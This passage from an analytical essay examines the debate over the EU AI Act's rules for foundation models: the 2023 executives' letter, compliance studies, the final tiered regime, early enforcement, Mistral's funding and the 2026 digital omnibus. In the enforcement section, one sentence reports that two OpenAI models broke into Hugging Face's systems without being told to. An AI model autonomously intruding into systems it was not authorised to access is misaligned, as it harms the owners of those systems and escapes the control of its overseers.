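Tudorache named nobody in the statements quoted by the press, but the charge fits Cédric O because of his stake in Mistral. It is less clear that the other signatories were "hijacked". Most ran companies that were more likely to buy foundation models than to build them. Tudorache could say that this proves his point, since buyers stood to gain from the documentation that Article 28b required and yet signed a letter against it. But they may also have feared higher prices or fewer European suppliers. Many had, or could reasonably have had, their own concerns about the rest of the AI Act, because a manufacturer or insurer that put AI to a high-risk use would have faced heavier duties than those in Article 28b. Siemens and Deutsche Telekom also have lawyers who can assess a draft law independently. There is good evidence that O organised the letter, but none that he misled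 the signatories.

Having an interest in the outcome does not make an argument wrong. Whether a fixed compliance cost burdens a start-up more than Google does not depend on who raises the point. If an interest were enough to discredit a proposal, it would also discredit amendments in Parliament's own draft. Krempl and Hahn, drawing on an investigation by TIME magazine, reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the AI Act and had proposed amendments that Parliament adopted. OpenAI had argued, among other things, that generative AI should not automatically count as high-risk.

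The executives gave no figures for the "disproportionate" costs they predicted, so readers had to rely on their judgement. This makes their interest in lighter rules matter more. Since they would profit from such rules, it is reasonable to rely less on their judgement and ask for evidence instead.

### Who would carry the burden

Tudorache's quoted statements leave out the best reply to the executives. If the law puts no duties on the makers of models, the companies that build on those models, many of them much smaller, have to do the work of making AI products safe and lawful. Francine Bennett, interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the ethics of AI, argued similarly in Fortune's report on the letter that without the rules "the full weight of compliance requirements" would fall on developers and deployers, and that this was more likely to stifle innovation. By developers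 she presumably meant companies that develop applications, since her argument would make little sense if she meant the makers of foundation models.

A firm of ten people might rent an American language model and build a tool for sorting job applications. Such a tool is high-risk, so the firm would have to show that it is accurate and that its makers have dealt with bias, which requires knowing how the model was trained. Without help from the law, the firm would have to negotiate for this information with a supplier thousands of times its size, which could refuse.

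Parliament had anticipated this problem. Article 28 required the maker of a foundation model to give documentation, technical access and other assistance to any company that built the model directly into a high-risk system. Article 28a protected start-ups and small and medium-sized firms from unfair terms imposed by suppliers in contracts for parts of a high-risk system. For example, a supplier could not use such a contract to pass its AI Act fines on to a start-up. Many of the letter's signatories ran young companies that might have benefited, but they did not mention these protections.

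Gahntz made the same point in August. He wrote that some risks depend on how people use a model, but that others can "best — or only" be dealt with by its original developer. He warned against the Council's version, which would have let developers avoid their responsibilities by ruling out high-risk uses in a "boilerplate legal disclaimer". The firm with the hiring tool would then have needed to find another model or take on the whole burden itself.

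Bengio and colleagues applied the argument to large industry. They feared that European manufacturers would be held responsible for unreliable models while the models' developers escaped responsibility, and they named aviation, cars and energy among the industries at risk. People from Airbus, Renault and E.ON had signed the executives' letter. Bengio and colleagues also predicted that compliance would act as a label of trust for European model developers and give them a competitive advantage. This is less convincing, at least within Europe, because American developers would have had to follow the same rules to sell there and could have claimed the same label.

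The executives' side can argue in reply that rules for model makers also hurt small firms. Georg Ringe, a law professor at the University of Hamburg who did not sign the letter, told Fortune that "the Googles of this world" have "an armada of lawyers", while start-ups might hesitate to do anything, or to do it in Europe. He acknowledged that regulating first can be an advantage, as when other countries copied the EU's data protection law.

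Bennett was worried about small firms that build on other companies' models, while Ringe was worried about those that train their own. The first group is surely much larger, because training a foundation model costs far more than renting one. That favours Bennett's argument, although a successful European developer could be worth more to the continent than its size suggests, since thousands of other firms might build on its models.

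Parliament did not have to choose between the two groups. Gahntz wanted lighter, proportionate duties for small open-source projects, and wrote that the AI Act might otherwise favour companies that keep their models closed. He added that Mozilla was not asking for an exemption for its own commercial activities. Bennett's argument is compatible with lighter duties for small projects, because faults spread furthest from the suppliers with the most customers. The argument also supports some parts of Article 28b better than others. A firm with a hiring tool needs a well-tested model and good documentation, but it gains little from the model's energy efficiency or a public summary of copyrighted training data.

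The executives could also have pointed out that they accepted a duty of care for model developers, at least in the letter's English version, and wanted the whole AI Act limited to broad principles, which would have reduced the burden on companies that use models too. Bennett's objection has little force against that full plan, but it is a strong objection to removing only Article 28b. That was the more likely result of a successful campaign, because Parliament and the Council both intended to keep detailed rules for high-risk uses.

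## What the final law and later events show

### Whether developers could comply

On 15 June 2023, two weeks before the executives' letter, Stanford University researchers published *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023), an early test of whether developers could obey Parliament's draft. They counted 22 requirements for foundation models and picked the 12 that an outsider could check from public information. They scored the main models of ten developers from 0 to 4 on each requirement, for a maximum of 48. Two researchers scored every model separately, with substantial agreement, and the whole team then settled the differences.

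No developer came close to full marks. BLOOM, an open model from the company Hugging Face and the research project BigScience, did best with 36 points. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 25, and the German start-up Aleph Alpha's model scored only 5. Most developers did badly on copyrighted training data, energy use, measures against risk, and testing. The draft also required developers to explain why they could not remove the remaining risks, and none did so.

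Bommasani and colleagues still called compliance feasible. They added up the better of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's scores on each requirement and got 42, so between them the two companies were already doing most of what the draft demanded. They thought much of the missing work was minimal compared with building a model.

But no actual developer scored 42 points. Open models did well on disclosing data and computing power, while closed ones did better on the requirements for deployment, because a developer that gives its model away cannot easily control what people do with it. To match Hugging Face's disclosures, OpenAI would have had to publish information that it was withholding, partly for competitive reasons. Publishing a list of safety measures is also much easier than making them work, and Bommasani and colleagues warned in a footnote that their scores understate the difficulty of complying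 with all 22 requirements, because the ten they left out include some of the most substantive.

The results give little support to the idea that only rich companies could comply. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, scored 19 out of 20 on data and computing power, while Anthropic got less than a quarter of the available points overall. Willingness to disclose seems to have mattered more than size, at least for the duties the researchers could check.

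The Stanford researchers did not estimate the cost of compliance, which could be high even where compliance is feasible. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, the European Commission has estimated the extra cost at €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. That estimate covers products such as hiring tools, not the models they are built on.

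Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, gave a rough indication of a model developer's compliance costs when he testified to the French parliamentary inquiry in May 2026. According to the Assemblée nationale's record, he said Mistral had a compliance team of five in a company of 1,000. If each member cost €200,000 a year, the team would cost €1 million, a thousandth of the €1 billion he said Mistral was spending on research and development that year. The AI Act would account for only part of that €1 million, because Mensch was also talking about data protection and copyright law.

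Mensch called the burden manageable for Mistral but said it would frighten someone just starting a company. His concern is reasonable, since five compliance staff would be half the workforce of a ten-person start-up. How many such a start-up would need depends on its legal duties, which are far fewer under the final law than under Parliament's proposal.

### The trilogue

In the autumn of 2023 the governments of France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for foundation models. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory reported in Social Europe that officials from the three countries met industry representatives in October to discuss cooperation on AI. Afterwards the German economy minister, Robert Habeck, called for "innovation-friendly regulation", including for general-purpose AI. Vranken wrote that the three governments' opposition had "severely derailed" the trilogue.

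He also wrote that Mistral had pressured the French government and Aleph Alpha the German one, and that Cédric O had played a key role in turning France against the rules. The article gives no example of a decision that O changed. O told the inquiry in 2026 only that Mistral had expressed scepticism at the time.

Other companies were lobbying for the same thing. In the second half of 2023, the *Joint letter from European industry players* asked the negotiators, including Tudorache and Benifei, to confine the rules for general-purpose AI to "systems deployed in high-risk applications". This restated the executives' June objection more precisely. The companies also said that requiring outside testing of every model, regardless of its risk, was unworkable.

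Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. They kept binding rules for models but divided the models into two tiers, with heavier duties only for those with "systemic risk". A model falls into the upper tier by default if its training took at least 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024.

### The final rules for general-purpose AI models

The law now requires every developer of a general-purpose AI model to have a copyright compliance policy and to publish a summary of the training content (European Commission, *Article 53*). Most developers must also write technical documentation for the authorities and for companies that want to build on the model. If a model has systemic risk, its developer must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report incidents (European Commission, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*).

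| Subject | Parliament's draft, June 2023 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing foreseeable harm | Every developer | Only developers of models with systemic risk |
| Information for the public | A detailed database entry and a summary of copyrighted training data | A summary of training content |
| Open-source models | No exemption | Exempt from the documentation duties, unless they have systemic risk |
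| Main enforcer | National authorities | The Commission, through its AI Office |
| Maximum fine | €10 million or 2 per cent of turnover | €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover |

The change is largest for small developers. Bommasani, Hau and colleagues compared the two texts in *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* when the law entered into force, and found that most of the law's requirements are about disclosure. For models without systemic risk, they counted only one duty beyond disclosure, to respect copyright law. A ten-person start-up with an open-source text generator would have had to fulfil every duty in Article 28b. It now only has to have a copyright policy, summarise its training content and cooperate with the authorities, though the maximum fine for neglecting these duties is higher.

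Several of these changes resemble what the executives had asked for. Most developers have lighter duties. The details are in a code of practice that technology companies took part in writing, and developers may use it to show that they comply. The AI Office is close to the expert European body the executives wanted and, unlike the version in Parliament's draft, it can enforce the rules for models.

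However, the executives lost on their main principle. The law still regulates models regardless of their use, and the threshold for the upper tier is a measure of the technology itself. According to the Assemblée nationale's record of his hearing, O objected that it makes no sense to impose the same rules on a powerful model whether it studies clouds for the weather service or serves cat videos. He would accept strict duties for a company in a risky field, or for one with so many users that the market depends on it. He also said, wrongly, that developers needed authorisation to train a model above the threshold. The law only requires them to notify the Commission.

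O's preference for counting users has support from people who wanted rules for models. In December 2023, the Stanford researchers proposed two tiers based mainly on a model's demonstrated impact on the market. The negotiators made computing power the default test but allowed the AI Office to consider other criteria, including the number of users.

There is too little evidence to credit the letter with the lighter regime. The three governments, Mistral, Aleph Alpha and other companies lobbied for weaker rules after it appeared, and the Stanford researchers recommended tiers for their own reasons. O connects the letter with the French government's position, but this is evidence of his own influence, not the letter's. It is also not obvious that the compromise was made for Mistral. Bommasani, Hau and colleagues reported estimates that eight models, including Mistral Large, met the threshold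 for systemic risk in August 2024.

The documentation duty, which protects companies that build on other people's models, largely survived. A firm that builds a hiring tool on another company's model can expect that supplier to explain what the model can and cannot do, and can report a supplier that doesn't through a channel the AI Office has set up. But if the firm builds on an open-source model without systemic risk, it has no right to this information. Researchers and the public lost more, because developers now give most of their information only to regulators and business customers.

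### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for those whose models have systemic risk. Enforcement began too recently to show whether the rules make models safer or drive anyone away.

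The Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A month earlier, two OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face's systems without being told to. Benifei complained that the EU had learned of this from "a company blog post" and urged the Office to use its powers more actively, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, published by the Chinese business news service Yicai.

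The incident weakens the executives' case for regulating uses alone. The models acted autonomously, so rules for hiring tools or credit scoring would not have covered the danger. But it involved one of the world's richest developers, so it supports the final law's upper tier more than the identical duties Parliament wanted to impose on all developers.

### Money and European models since 2023

The flight of companies and capital that the executives predicted has not affected Mistral. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, led Mistral's funding round in 2025. Mistral raised another €3 billion in September 2026. Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* calls this the largest equity round ever completed by a European technology company. The round nearly doubled Mistral's valuation, according to Euronews' *French start-up Mistral AI raises €3 billion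 in Samsung-led round* (2026).

American investors such as Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz took part in the round, so European regulation did not put them off. Samsung led it, and one co-leader was the Scaleup Europe Fund, which *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes as the European Commission's own. The Commission, which enforces the rules for models, is therefore also helping to finance a company that has to obey them.

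One company's success is little evidence about the others, and nobody can count the start-ups that people decided not to found. The MP Cyrielle Chatelain remarked that the AI Act had not stopped Mistral from growing. O replied that Mistral was older than the law, and that it was a very good question whether anyone could have founded it afterwards. But the Commission's proposal was two years old when Mistral started, and the company raised its first €100 million in the same month that Parliament adopted Article 28b. Its investors committed their money while the strictest rules were under discussion, although they may have expected the governments to soften them.

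O himself gave the more recent example of Yann LeCun, who signed the 2023 letter while at Meta and had just founded a start-up, raising €1 billion within weeks on only an idea. O said this would have been impossible in France or Europe ten years earlier. LeCun raised the money after the rules for models had begun to apply, though few founders have his reputation.

However, Europe has not caught up. The strongest models at the end of 2026 are American, and all of Mistral's main competitors come from outside Europe. O told the inquiry that OpenAI had raised €180 billion two weeks earlier, which is sixty times Mistral's record round.

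When asked what Europe had got wrong, O said the first problem for its sovereignty was money. He said European start-ups can raise €10 million to €30 million fairly easily but struggle to raise much more, because Europeans keep most of their savings in safe assets such as property and government bonds. The United States, by contrast, has huge pension funds that put a small share of their assets into risky companies. O added that the financing problem would remain even in a perfectly favourable environment. He still thought Europe's fear of risk held back innovation, but his emphasis differed from that of the 2023 letter, which predicted that the draft law would cause a loss of capital.

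Mensch called the lack of a single European market, rather than the AI Act, the main burden, because a company that expands into another country has to set up a new legal entity and learn new rules on employment, tax and share options. He did say that France was losing many entrepreneurs to the United States and that some investors thought Europe regulated too much, but he gave no numbers.

The timing also makes it hard to blame the AI Act for the gap. O said that American venture capital investment had been 15 times Europe's some fifteen or twenty years earlier and three times Europe's in 2022, and he feared that the gap had widened again with the rise of AI. Earlier in the same hearing he had put the ratio at about ten to one, from memory and without giving a year, so his figures are only a rough guide. Even so, Europe was far behind long before anyone drafted rules for foundation models,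 and it was gaining ground in the first year and a half after the Commission proposed the AI Act.

The rules could still have done harm before they applied. Investors with a ten-year fund care about what the law will require in year three, and a founder who expects years of legal uncertainty may prefer to start in California. This effect is difficult to measure because the boom that followed ChatGPT changed investment everywhere while the EU was still negotiating. Some deterrence is plausible, but people on the executives' side now rank other causes above it.

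### The 2025 letter and the digital omnibus

On 3 July 2025 SiliconANGLE's *Europe’s biggest companies call for two-year pause on EU’s landmark AI Act* (2025) reported that the chief executives of 44 companies had written to the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. They asked for a two-year delay to the AI Act, saying its "unclear, overlapping" rules would discourage investment. The signatories again included executives from Airbus, Carrefour and Mistral, alongside those from Mercedes-Benz, BNP Paribas, Philips and ASML. Mensch signed both letters as Mistral's chief executive. Airbus's chief executive, who was not on the 2023 list, signed the 2025 letter.

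The sponsor was the European AI Champions initiative, a coalition of 110 companies. Investors and the founders of more than thirty start-ups sent a separate letter that week, warning that unclear rules for general-purpose models could lead to inconsistent national regulations.

The 2025 complaint was stronger than the 2023 one because the companies could point to specific delays. The code of practice for models was due in May 2025 but was still unpublished a month before the duties took effect. Europe's standards bodies also missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the standards on high-risk systems. They published the first one in October 2026, and by then the Commission had still not requested any for models, according to *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing by Parliament's research service. Developers can follow the code, but only a formal standard gives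 them a presumption of compliance. More than three years after Tudorache's rebuttal, the industry-led standards process has produced very little.

The Commission first answered that it was "fully committed to the main goals of the AI Act", and the duties for models took effect on schedule that August. But in November 2025 it proposed the "digital omnibus on AI", a set of amendments to the law. Industry and member states had complained about the missing standards, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the Commission wanted the start date of the high-risk rules to depend on when the standards and other support were ready, but Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates.

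Parliament approved the omnibus on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to a European Parliament press release. It has been in force since 27 July 2026, and it treats high-risk systems and models very differently, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) sets out:

- The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess creditworthiness, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.
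- The rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices and toys, will apply from 2 August 2028.
- The rules for general-purpose AI models continue to apply as planned, without any delay.

The chief executives therefore got sixteen months of the two-year delay they wanted for stand-alone high-risk systems, and no delay for models. Manufacturers also gained a lasting concession. According to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery, and the Commission can set separate requirements for it. The omnibus also made the AI Office solely responsible for supervising many AI systems whose developer also makes the underlying model, which moves the law closer to the single expert regulator that the executives had asked for in 2023.

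Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who considers the high-risk rules excessive, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and writes that Brussels has only gained time. O had the opposite objection. He told the inquiry, while the delay was still under negotiation, that he regretted it.
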